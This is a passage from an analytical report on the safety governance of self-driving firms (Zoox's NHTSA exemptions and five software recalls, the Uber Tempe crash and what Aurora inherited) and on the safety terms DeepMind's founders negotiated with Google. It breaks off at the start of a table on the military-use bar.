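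Zoox applied for an exemption in June 2025 without conceding the point. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), it maintained that it had certified in good faith and told NHTSA that its robotaxis would stay on the road while the agency considered the request. On 4 August 2025, NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the investigation, which had grown from one vehicle to 64. The *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its own vehicles when it could have sought an exemption.

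Zoox certified the car two years after the sale, so Amazon either approved of the strategy or didn't interfere with it. Zoox says it had set out "from the beginning" to meet every standard, which would mean the plan predates Amazon's ownership.

### What the exemptions demand

The 2025 exemption allowed Zoox to demonstrate its robotaxis to the public for a year, without fares. NHTSA (2025) required Zoox to remove or cover the labels on which it had claimed full compliance. At first, Zoox could run no more than 50 of the vehicles at a time. To run more, it had to submit a month of data, meet with the agency and reasonably consider its comments. The robotaxis could use only roads with speed limits up to 25 miles per hour in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 around Las Vegas. They had to stay off the road in heavy rain, fog or smoke. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty and ready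 to stop any of them.

NHTSA also required Zoox to report any crash or injury within one business day, and lesser events within five business days, such as an unexpected lane departure or a car stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. Every month, Zoox had to report unplanned software shutdowns, lost connections, very hard braking and the miles each vehicle had driven.

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after receiving its first exemption. NHTSA granted it eleven months later, for the period from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It covers parts of eight standards, including the one on window glass. Zoox may add up to 2,500 vehicles a year, which would take it from 105 robotaxis to around 5,000. NHTSA will control this growth through "Operational Authorizations", which set the conditions of use (NHTSA, 2026). According to the law firm Baker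 Donelson, a company can start under a first authorization and later ask NHTSA to widen it.

None of this is a federal finding that the software drives well. NHTSA acknowledged in its decision that when it rules on an exemption, it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from driving software, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). It can check whether a car without a brake pedal stops in as short a distance as a car with one, but no federal standard yet exists for judging whether the software will brake when it should. NHTSA hopes to develop the first such standards over the next three years.

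### Five recalls

A recall of driving software brings no cars back to a garage. The company updates the software and files a report with NHTSA that describes the defect and how it came to light. Zoox has filed these:

| First incident | Vehicles | Fix on all affected vehicles | First recall report | Pause of driverless cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 April 2024, Las Vegas: a motorcyclist hit the back of a test car that braked too hard; a similar crash followed in San Francisco four days later | 258 | 7 November 2024 (197 days) | 13 March 2025 (323 days) | None reported |
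| 8 April 2025, Las Vegas: an empty robotaxi and a car collided | 270 | 17 April (9 days) | 1 May (23 days) | Everywhere at first; slower routes reopened after two days |
| 8 May 2025, San Francisco: an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi and fell, and the robotaxi began to move | 270 | 21 May (13 days) | 22 May (14 days) | Everywhere until the fix |
| 26 August 2025: a robotaxi turned wide and stopped in front of the oncoming lane | 332 | 19 December (115 days) | 22 December (118 days) | None reported |
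| 20 June 2026, Las Vegas: an empty robotaxi drove through smoke into a fire scene | 105 | 15 July (25 days) | 8 July (18 days) | None reported |

The last count is lower because it covers only robotaxis, while the 2025 reports also included the converted test cars.

Zoox contested the first recall. It took interim steps the day after each crash and offered to discuss both crashes with NHTSA, which opened an investigation on 10 May 2024. For months afterwards, Zoox told the agency that its cars' hard braking was not a defect, because the situations that caused it were rare and the harm was slight. Its Safety Committee then agreed to a recall "in light of NHTSA's position". NHTSA attributed four collisions in part to Zoox's cars in its summary of the case, a second *ODI Resume* (2025). All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three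 caused injuries.

Zoox moved much faster the following month. After the Las Vegas collision, which injured nobody, it stopped all its driverless cars. Within two days, its engineers established that the fault appeared only above 40 miles per hour. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) explains that the software could predict too confidently that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep going, and then plan a path around a movement that never happened.

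The scooter crash exposed a more disturbing fault. The software could lose track of a person lying beside a stationary robotaxi, and the car could then drive off. The robotaxi in San Francisco did not touch the fallen rider, who had minor injuries from the first impact. But 19 months earlier, a Cruise car in the same city had also lost track of a woman and dragged her, and Zoox still discovered its own version of the problem through an accident. Zoox handled the aftermath far better than Cruise had. It reported the crash to NHTSA the next day and offered to discuss it, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), in which it states plainly that the car moved while the rider was on the ground.

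Zoox issued its fourth recall after finding 62 occasions between late August and early December 2025, about four a week, when its cars had needlessly crossed a lane line at or near an intersection. No crash prompted the recall. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) attributes the crossings to several causes, such as software that mislabelled double-parked vehicles. A first update in November fixed only some of these causes. Zoox seems to have searched diligently for the rest, but it could hardly have kept the problem private, because the exemption that required it to report unexpected lane departures had taken effect 22 days before the first incident.

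Zoox issued the smoke recall after a single incident, which caused no injuries. A robotaxi drove into an emergency scene before firefighters had put out traffic cones, braked hard and stopped until a remote worker guided it back. The 2025 exemption from NHTSA barred Zoox from operating in heavy smoke, but the software could not reliably detect it, so compliance depended on the people watching remotely. Zoox informed NHTSA five days after the incident, citing its duty under the exemption programme, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). NHTSA was already pressing the whole industry about emergency scenes, as Campbell (2026) noted in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*.

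Zoox became much quicker to file recall reports. It filed the first one 126 days after the fix had reached the whole fleet. It filed the next three within two weeks of their fixes, and the smoke report a week before its fix.

Recall reports can omit harm to Zoox's own staff. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres have injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, some of whom needed months off work. Zoox had described its hard-braking software as "over-cautious", but such braking may still hurt the test driver.

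### What a small fleet can hide

The count of five recalls does not show how often Zoox's vehicles crash, and the recall reports give no mileage. NHTSA has received monthly mileage for the exempted vehicles since August 2025, along with the crash notices, so it can calculate a crash rate for them. That rate would be very uncertain while the fleet is small.

Suppose 50 robotaxis each drive 100 miles a day, or about 1.8 million miles a year in total, and their software has a flaw that causes a serious crash once every 2 million miles on average. The expected number of such crashes in a year is 0.91, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.91), or about 40%. A year without such a crash would therefore be weak evidence that the flaw was absent. By a standard rule of thumb, if no crash occurs in *n* miles, the data are compatible at the 95% level with a true rate as high as 3/*n* per mile. Here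 that is about one crash every 600,000 miles, more than three times the assumed rate.

If 5,000 robotaxis drove the same daily distance with the same flaw, they would have about 91 of these crashes a year, or one every four days. Two crashes in one month could also make a small fleet look far more dangerous than it is.

### Amazon's patience or regulators' pressure

The best evidence that Amazon is a patient owner comes from the spring of 2025, when Zoox twice stopped its entire driverless fleet, once over a collision that injured nobody. The exemption, with its reporting duties, was still months away. A startup short of cash would have found it harder to pause. But the pauses cost little, because the robotaxis were carrying employees and guests and earning nothing. Zoox also had good reason to look careful, since it had just lost its argument over the first recall and would ask NHTSA for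 the exemption two weeks after filing the third.

The slow launch is much weaker evidence of patience. In 2022 Zoox chose the only way to put its vehicle on the road without advance federal approval. If NHTSA had accepted the label, federal law would not have stopped Zoox from charging fares years earlier, so the delay is little evidence of the pace Amazon or Zoox would have chosen. Amazon did keep funding Zoox throughout, unlike GM, which stopped funding Cruise.

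NHTSA clearly influenced how openly Zoox reported defects, but it seems to have had less influence on whether Zoox repaired them. Zoox filed its first recall only after NHTSA insisted, and filed promptly from then on. Zoox had already taken its interim steps in April 2024, before NHTSA opened the investigation, and it finished the permanent fix during the investigation, four months before agreeing to a recall.

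Comparing the Safety Committee's minutes with NHTSA's record of its calls with Zoox would show who first proposed each of the later recalls. Amazon's budget papers would show whether Zoox's funding depends on launch dates, as SoftBank's second payment to Cruise did. It would be even more useful to find a launch that Zoox postponed because the car had failed one of Zoox's own tests, when the company already had every permit it needed.

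Once Zoox's planned growth puts thousands of robotaxis into paid service, stopping them all after a harmless collision will be expensive. If Zoox did so without an order from NHTSA, that would be good evidence that Amazon is a patient owner. The 62 lane crossings are weak evidence of the opposite. They happened after NHTSA had cleared Zoox to carry the public, and Zoox reported no pause during the almost four months it spent on a complete fix. Nobody was hurt, so continuing may have been reasonable, but Zoox has not published the threshold at which it would have stopped.

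## What Aurora took over from Uber's self-driving unit

Aurora already made self-driving software when it agreed, in December 2020, to take over Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group. It knew the work far better than Amazon or GM had when they bought Zoox and Cruise. One of the unit's cars had killed a pedestrian less than three years earlier. The unit had since rebuilt its safety practices almost from nothing, but no law required Aurora to keep them.

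### The crash in Tempe

Uber's unit was not safety-focused before the crash. It employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road testing, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

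On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. At 44 miles per hour, the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop.

The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual behaviour of that class. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the past positions. It treated any object it could not classify as if it were stationary.

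| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
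| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, although people at Uber knew about the hazard. The operators supervising its cars from inside routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

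When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake for a full second. Uber had designed this pause, called "action suppression", so that false alarms would not make its cars brake violently. The operator got no warning during the pause. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Because hard braking could not prevent this one, the car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit her at 39 miles per hour.

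Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and, going by the recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from her. With braking building up at that limit, the car's speed after *t* seconds would be 19.3 − 2.5*t*² metres per second, so it would have hit her at about 35 miles per hour even without the pause. Uber later raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have cut the impact speed to roughly 23 miles per hour.

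The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have avoided the woman or hit her at a much lower speed. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of her movements, the system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and also found that the standard car either missed it or slowed significantly. Uber had set the factory system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other. VentureBeat's *Uber announces independent self-driving safety and responsibility board* (2019) quotes another reason from Uber's internal documents, which was to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior".

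That left the operator as the last safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for nearly a third of the trip. An attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, which allowed it to run more test cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine. Uber should have checked more often after finding so many violations in so few checks.

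The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".

### What Uber rebuilt before the sale

Uber stopped testing the next day. It closed its Arizona programme that May and laid off almost 300 workers, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. Its cars returned to Pittsburgh's streets that summer, driven by people. On 20 December 2018 Uber switched the self-driving software back on, but only on a one-mile loop near its headquarters and at no more than 25 miles per hour. It was still keeping to that loop when the NTSB reported eleven months later.

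Uber dropped action suppression and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when reclassifying it. It also moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. That took nine months at most, so Uber could have removed the obstacle it had cited before the crash. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms since dropping action suppression. That was encouraging, but results from a 25-mile-per-hour loop are weak evidence about higher speeds.

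Each test car again carried two people. Each person had at least 30 hours of training and could spend no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. If the person in that seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber also gave its safety staff some independence. It put an experienced outsider in charge of a new safety department, separate from the teams that developed and tested the software. Any employee could report a concern and ask for testing to stop. In a document for Congress, Uber (2020) described the reporting system as anonymous and protected against retaliation.

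A law firm that Uber had hired to examine its safety culture recommended an outside advisory board in 2018, and Uber announced the board's six members about a year later. They included a former Boeing test pilot and a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The board met quarterly to review policies and suggest changes. VentureBeat's description of its duties does not include the power to stop a test or a launch.

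In July 2019 Uber published a framework for its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Quartz's *Uber’s launched its safety case for self-driving cars*, Uber presented the framework as the industry's first and invited competitors to adopt it. Because the framework was public, outsiders could test it. In *Experimental Conformance Evaluation on UBER ATG Safety Case Framework with ANSI/UL 4600*, Taguchi and Ishikawa (2021) checked it against an American safety standard for autonomous products.

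*Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), a blog review of the unit's first safety report, gave Uber credit for openness and found the report more detailed than most in the industry. In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"* (2019), the software safety specialist Martyn Thomas objected that Uber had published goals without saying how safe is safe enough or what evidence would prove it. His objection is fair, because a framework only outlines an argument, and a company can publish a good one before it has any of the evidence.

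Uber also began building a safety management system like those airlines use, a set of company-wide procedures for finding risks, reducing them and checking that the remedies work. In May 2019 Uber told the NTSB that it would need four to five years to finish the system, and the NTSB recommended that Uber complete it. On that schedule, the work would have been less than half done when Uber sold the unit.

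### The terms of the sale

Uber gave Aurora its self-driving unit and $400 million in cash in exchange for a minority stake, whereas GM and Amazon paid for the companies they acquired. The unit's value had fallen 45% since the previous year, according to Tech Brew's *Uber divests future tech bets* (2020). The companies completed the deal in January 2021.

The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation* reported that a second Uber representative would join Uber's chief executive on Aurora's board. Two directors can ask questions and press for an earlier launch. But residual control of the unit passed to Aurora, which could have closed the safety department or dissolved the advisory board the following week.

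The deal brought 1,200 people into a company of 600, according to *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* (Crowe, 2020), so Aurora could hardly impose its own habits on the newcomers, whereas GM later could at Cruise. Eric Meyhofer, who had led the unit before and after the crash, did not move to Aurora.

Aurora credited the unit with "a strong safety culture" when it announced the deal, but a buyer's press release is poor evidence of what that culture was like. Thirteen months earlier, the NTSB had called the unit's safety culture inadequate, although its criticism concerned the period before the crash.

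### What moved and what may have moved

Aurora took on the unit's head of safety, Nat Beuse, a former NHTSA official. He was "instrumental" in the unit's new approach after the crash, according to Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021). He became Aurora's vice president of safety and, in April 2023, its chief safety officer. He knew why Uber had adopted each practice and was in a position to defend it at Aurora. The other 1,200 employees were counted at the sale as due to transfer, and that count doesn't show how many of the safety engineers and trained operators stayed.

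In June 2021, Aurora announced what it called its first Safety Advisory Board. The list of members in *Our updated safety report and first-ever Safety Advisory Board* (Beuse, 2021) includes all six members of Uber's advisory board. Aurora later added Karen Rasmussen, who ran a safety association for trucking companies. The new board had much the same task as the old one, which was to offer an outside view and feedback. The members from Uber's board remembered the unit's recovery, but they still served at the company's invitation.

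Aurora's rules for reporting concerns closely resemble Uber's. Aurora's *Self Driving and SMS* (2021) describes a policy that protects anyone who reports a concern, from vehicle operators to the chief executive. Staff can look up the reports and their status on the company's internal website to see whether managers act on them. A board of senior staff from different departments reviews active safety issues. Given the resemblance, Aurora probably modeled its rules on Uber's, but airlines have similar rules, and Aurora could have borrowed from them directly.

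Sources conflict on when the NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber's unit about a safety management system. In an interview published in June by Aurora (2021), the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the agency had recently closed the recommendation with the grade "Exceeds Recommended Action". It had given that grade to only five other highway recommendations since 2010. But the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* dates the closure to 26 April 2024. Sumwalt described the closure nearly three years before that date, so the date may be an error or may refer to a later administrative step.

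If the NTSB did close the recommendation in 2021, either the unit finished years ahead of its own schedule or the agency accepted partial implementation. A month after the interview, Aurora wrote that it was still building its own system, so the grade is better evidence of what the unit did under Uber than of what Aurora adopted.

Test vehicles and simulation tools are the hardest items to trace. They would normally pass to the buyer with the unit, but Aurora's continued use of them can only be presumed. Uber's cars were Volvo SUVs, whereas Aurora planned to launch heavy trucks first. Aurora's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022) mentions a "Virtual Testing Suite", but the name doesn't indicate how much of Uber's simulator went into it.

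### Two safety cases with the same outline

Steve Kenner, who became Cruise's chief safety officer in 2024, ran product safety engineering at Uber's self-driving unit in 2019. His slides for a federal workshop that June, *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (Kenner, 2019), gave the principles that the unit's safety case had to satisfy: the vehicle should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

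Aurora published its own framework in August 2021, seven months after completing the purchase. At the top stands the claim that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this claim into five goals with the same five names as Uber's:

- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- **Fail-safe:** it remains so when something breaks.
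- **Continuously improving:** the company evaluates and corrects every safety problem it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk.
- **Resilient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- **Trustworthy:** the enterprise running it deserves trust.

Aurora and Uber's self-driving unit are very unlikely to have chosen the same five headings independently, especially since Aurora had just hired the unit's head of safety. A single shared heading, such as "fail-safe", could be a coincidence, but all five matching is enough to show that Aurora took over the outline.

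Beyond the framework's outline, any borrowing from Uber's unit can only be presumed. Aurora splits each goal into narrower claims and attaches evidence to them. There are 460 of these claims, according to slides by Aurora (2024). One is that the company measures safety indicators and uses them to monitor safety. Aurora said when it introduced the framework that the evidence could be test results, peer reviews or audits.

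Aurora could take over Uber's safety questions, and perhaps some procedures for answering them, but it needed new evidence for most claims about driving because a safety case applies only to a stated use. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash supported a claim about a Volvo with Uber's sensors and software, not about a loaded truck on a Texas highway. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle at 65 miles per hour needs almost seven times the distance it needs at 25, even before accounting for the truck's extra weight.

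Thomas's objection also applies to Aurora's framework. Aurora decides which claims are relevant to each launch, gathers the evidence and judges whether it is sufficient. It has published the framework's top four levels, so outsiders can see what it promises to prove. To judge its testing discipline, they would also need the pass marks and the date Aurora set them.

### Aurora's launch dates

In its 2022 self-assessment, Aurora pledged not to launch its trucks until it had completed the safety case for its first driverless operations. This was a stronger commitment than GM's statement that safety would be Cruise's "gating metric", because it required Aurora to finish a specific piece of work. But Aurora controlled the safety case, and no regulator had to approve it.

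While preparing to list its shares in 2021, Aurora told investors that driverless trucks would start work in late 2023. It then moved the launch to the end of 2024. In October 2024 it postponed the launch again, to April 2025, saying that it still had validation work to finish. This last delay fits the pledge, but it is not firm evidence of testing discipline, because Aurora did not name a test that the trucks had failed, and development schedules also slip for reasons unrelated to safety.

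Aurora published a driverless safety report in March 2025 and began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving at the end of April, meeting its third target date. Less than three weeks later, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which had built the trucks and was concerned that they contained prototype parts. Aurora maintained that its testing showed the trucks were safe without anyone there. The observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, was not supposed to drive, and the software remained responsible for everything, including pulling over in an emergency.

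Aurora began running its driverless service at night in July 2025 and extended it from Fort Worth to El Paso that October, according to the company's announcements. In spring 2026 it announced a route to Oklahoma City with Volvo and a carrier's plan to expand its autonomous fleet to 500 trucks.

By October 2025 Aurora had reported more than 100,000 driverless miles and no collision for which its software was to blame. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Zoox, the true rate could still be as high as about one such collision every 33,000 miles. The mileage is too small to show anything about fatal crashes, which trucks with human drivers have only once in tens of millions of miles. Aurora also decided for itself whether its software was to blame. A count of all collisions, with the mileage for each route, would be more informative.

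### A specialist under pressure

GM could end Cruise's robotaxi service and go on selling cars. Aurora has no other business, so its safety staff don't have to worry that a parent company with different priorities will cancel their work. But Aurora also has no profitable product to fund another year of testing. In this respect it is more like a startup running short of cash than like Zoox under Amazon. Its two missed dates suggest that investors' money let it resist the financial pressure for a while.

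A self-driving specialist also has to get its vehicles from another company. PACCAR did not own Aurora, but it supplied trucks that Aurora needed, so it had enough influence to get a person put back in the cab after the launch. Cruise's carmaker, General Motors, also owned Cruise and had promised investors a billion dollars in revenue from it. PACCAR hoped to profit from driverless trucks too, but it could ask for more caution without missing a revenue target it had set for Aurora. However, PACCAR's request concerned the truck's parts, and Aurora had no equally powerful partner to question its software.

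## What became of the safety promises Google made to DeepMind

DeepMind's founders had bargaining power in 2013 because Google wanted their researchers, much as PACCAR could insist on a person in Aurora's cabs because Aurora needed PACCAR's trucks. The founders used that power to obtain three safety terms before they sold. The terms turned a few decisions that would otherwise have passed to Google into what Grossman and Hart call specific rights. By 2026 one of the terms had clearly lapsed, and outsiders could not tell whether the other two were still in force.

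### Three terms that nobody has published

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. They did not have to sell the company. DeepMind had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund its research by designing games, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's March 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. He wanted its money and computing power without giving up control of DeepMind's work.

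| Term | Purpose | Who could enforce it | How outsiders know of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics and safety board | Prevent abuse of Google's AI | No known outsider; its members and powers were secret | A leak, which DeepMind's managers later confirmed |
| Bar on military and intelligence use | Keep DeepMind's technology away from armed forces and spy agencies | Presumably only the parties to the sale | Hassabis's own description |
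| Ethics and Safety Review Agreement | Give the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind builds | DeepMind and the board, against Google | An anonymous source in Hodson's article |

The public first heard of the ethics board through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. The Guardian reported in January 2017 that it had asked Google and DeepMind many times who sat on the board, what they discussed and whether the board had ever met, and that it had received one answer on the record in three years. That October DeepMind opened a research unit on ethics and society, which was separate from the board (Silicon Republic, *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society*, 2017). Outsiders cannot check whether a company follows a secret board's advice, even if the advice is good, and the members cannot easily appeal to the public if the company ignores it.

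Hassabis has said that the acquisition agreement ruled out using DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes" (quoted in Turner, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). In a later interview, a TIME journalist told Hassabis that he had signed a contract with such a term, and he did not dispute it (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). The ban therefore very probably existed, but its exact wording and any exceptions remain unknown.

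The agreement was also hard to enforce. Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue over it, and here they were Google and the people selling DeepMind. After the sale, DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent company. The founders may have had their own claim, but they now worked for Google, and anyone with the right to enforce the agreement's terms could also have agreed to drop them.

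The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement is the most ambitious of the three terms and has the least evidence behind it. Hodson's source, "a person familiar with the transaction", said that both companies signed it in the year before the sale and that senior barristers in London drew it up. Another source said all three founders sat on the ethics board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. Hodson's source gave specific details and so probably did not invent the agreement, but may have overstated what it could do.

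Even if the source is right, the agreement covers only DeepMind's core AGI technology, so someone has to decide when AGI exists. Hassabis told Perrigo that AGI must have every cognitive ability people have. As a test, he suggested asking whether the system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. Under a definition this strict, Google could sell many generations of powerful models before the agreement applied to any of them.

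### Six years of trying to get something stronger

Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026), describes how DeepMind's founders tried to turn these terms into a structure that Google could not override. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. His account is therefore unusually well informed about DeepMind's side of the talks, and probably closer to Hassabis's view of them than to Alphabet's. (Alphabet is the holding company that Google set up above itself in 2015.)

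The safety board met in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company of Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind. Silicon Republic reports that the board met in early 2016, which may refer to a different meeting. In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, a competing laboratory, which gave Google an obvious reason not to show the board its unpublished research. The same conflict can arise on other oversight boards, because people who know enough about advanced AI to oversee it often want to build it themselves.

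The founders next proposed a nine-seat board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members. Either company would have needed at least two of the independents to win a disputed vote. Alphabet would have had much less power than GM had at Cruise, where GM executives held four of seven seats. But the balance depended on who chose the independents. Alphabet would also still have owned all the shares, and a British company's sole shareholder can dismiss its directors by a simple vote, so Alphabet could have replaced a board that defied it.

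A company limited by guarantee would have closed that gap. This British legal form, common among charities, has no shares, so nobody can gain control by buying it. Its members instead promise to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails. But Alphabet owned DeepMind and had to agree to the change, which would have meant giving up residual control of a company whose losses it was still covering. The founders could offer little in return except their willingness to stay.

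Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion to support an independent DeepMind. This made the founders' threat to leave more believable, but it didn't give them a way to take the company with them. According to Hodson, DeepMind lost £282 million (about $365 million) in 2017. It also billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, income it might not have kept after a split. Without that income, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted a little over two years at 2017 spending levels. DeepMind also relied on Google's computers, and Google owned DeepMind's existing software.

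The founders came closest in 2018, when the two sides signed a term sheet that included $15 billion in funding. That was about 40 times DeepMind's 2017 loss, although its costs were rising quickly. A term sheet records the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract, and either side can normally still withdraw.

Alphabet walked away from the talks in 2021, after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused to let DeepMind become semi-independent. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was running Alphabet when the two sides signed the term sheet, and Hodson described him as DeepMind's sympathiser "at the highest level". Pichai replaced him in December 2019, and the founders had no binding agreement that would outlast the change.

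Alphabet had a clear commercial reason to refuse. It would have kept paying for a laboratory whose best work it could no longer count on using, while its competitors remained free to use theirs. The founders were asking for control over how the laboratory's work was used, which a buyer is especially reluctant to give up. Refusing on those grounds doesn't mean that Alphabet cared little about safety.

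### The panel that could publish but not stop anything

DeepMind had meanwhile tried more open oversight in its health division, which Suleyman ran from February 2016. The division's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. The app used a standard formula from England's National Health Service (NHS) and no AI, but it needed the records of very many patients, so Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of nine people from health care, technology and public life.

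Members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel signed no secrecy agreement, set their own agenda and were free to talk to the press, according to the panel's first annual report (2017). DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on staff and outside experts without its approval, and required only that they publish a report every year. Suleyman wrote in the report that he wanted people who would "yell at us", and admitted that the company's lawyers had needed some persuading.

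The panel used this freedom to commission its own legal opinion on how the Royal Free, a London hospital group, had shared patient data with DeepMind. In July 2017 Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. The regulator agreed with the panel's lawyer that the hospital had been responsible for the data and that DeepMind had only processed it on the hospital's behalf. The panel also paid for security tests, which found minor weaknesses, and checked a year later what DeepMind had done about them.

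The panel was independent in the sense used here, because it could reach and report findings without permission, but it had no power to act on them. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, according to people who spoke to Hodson. They said he had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its members had a more radical kind of power than directors, because directors have to keep a company's secrets.

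Huppert had a point about publicity, since few company directors could have published so much criticism. Bracken's remedy might not have saved the panel, because an owner can also dismiss non-executive directors. But the panel depended on DeepMind for its existence as well as its budget. Under arrangements set out in 2018, Suleyman, as DeepMind's head of applied AI, had the final say on each new member.

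In June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) noted that DeepMind Health had promised more than the law required, and asked whether Alphabet or a new chief executive could reverse those promises: "could this all be ended?" The panel recommended finding ways to keep public commitments reliable after a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. DeepMind (2018) replied that it was working on its longer-term business model and would share its ideas once they were further ahead.

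Five months later, on 13 November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the panel closed. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that the partner hospitals had received three days' notice.

Google and DeepMind gave reasons for both decisions. DeepMind's leaders argued in *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) that Google's size would bring the app to far more patients, and they called the move a milestone. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity, whereas Streams would now be part of a global effort. DeepMind also said that a panel so focused on Britain was unlikely to suit an international body, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

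This is a fair argument for changing the panel, since experts on the NHS would have had little to offer on hospitals in other countries. But it was a poor reason to close the panel before another was ready, because the hospitals using Streams were British. The panel had also written that its twelve principles, on matters such as privacy and openness, should apply worldwide. According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

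Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Hodson wrote that the transfer seemed to break that promise. DeepMind answered that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products just because Streams was becoming a Google service. The panel had already warned that the promise was too loosely worded. DeepMind was using Google's cloud storage in a breast-screening project, which some people might have considered a breach.

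The data regulator said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place, whoever ran the app. Google could close the panel on its own, but it could not release itself from data protection law or the hospitals' contracts.

### How the military bar ended

The bar of 2014 covered any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. Later promises were narrower.

| Date | Document | What it ruled out |
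| --- | --- | --- |
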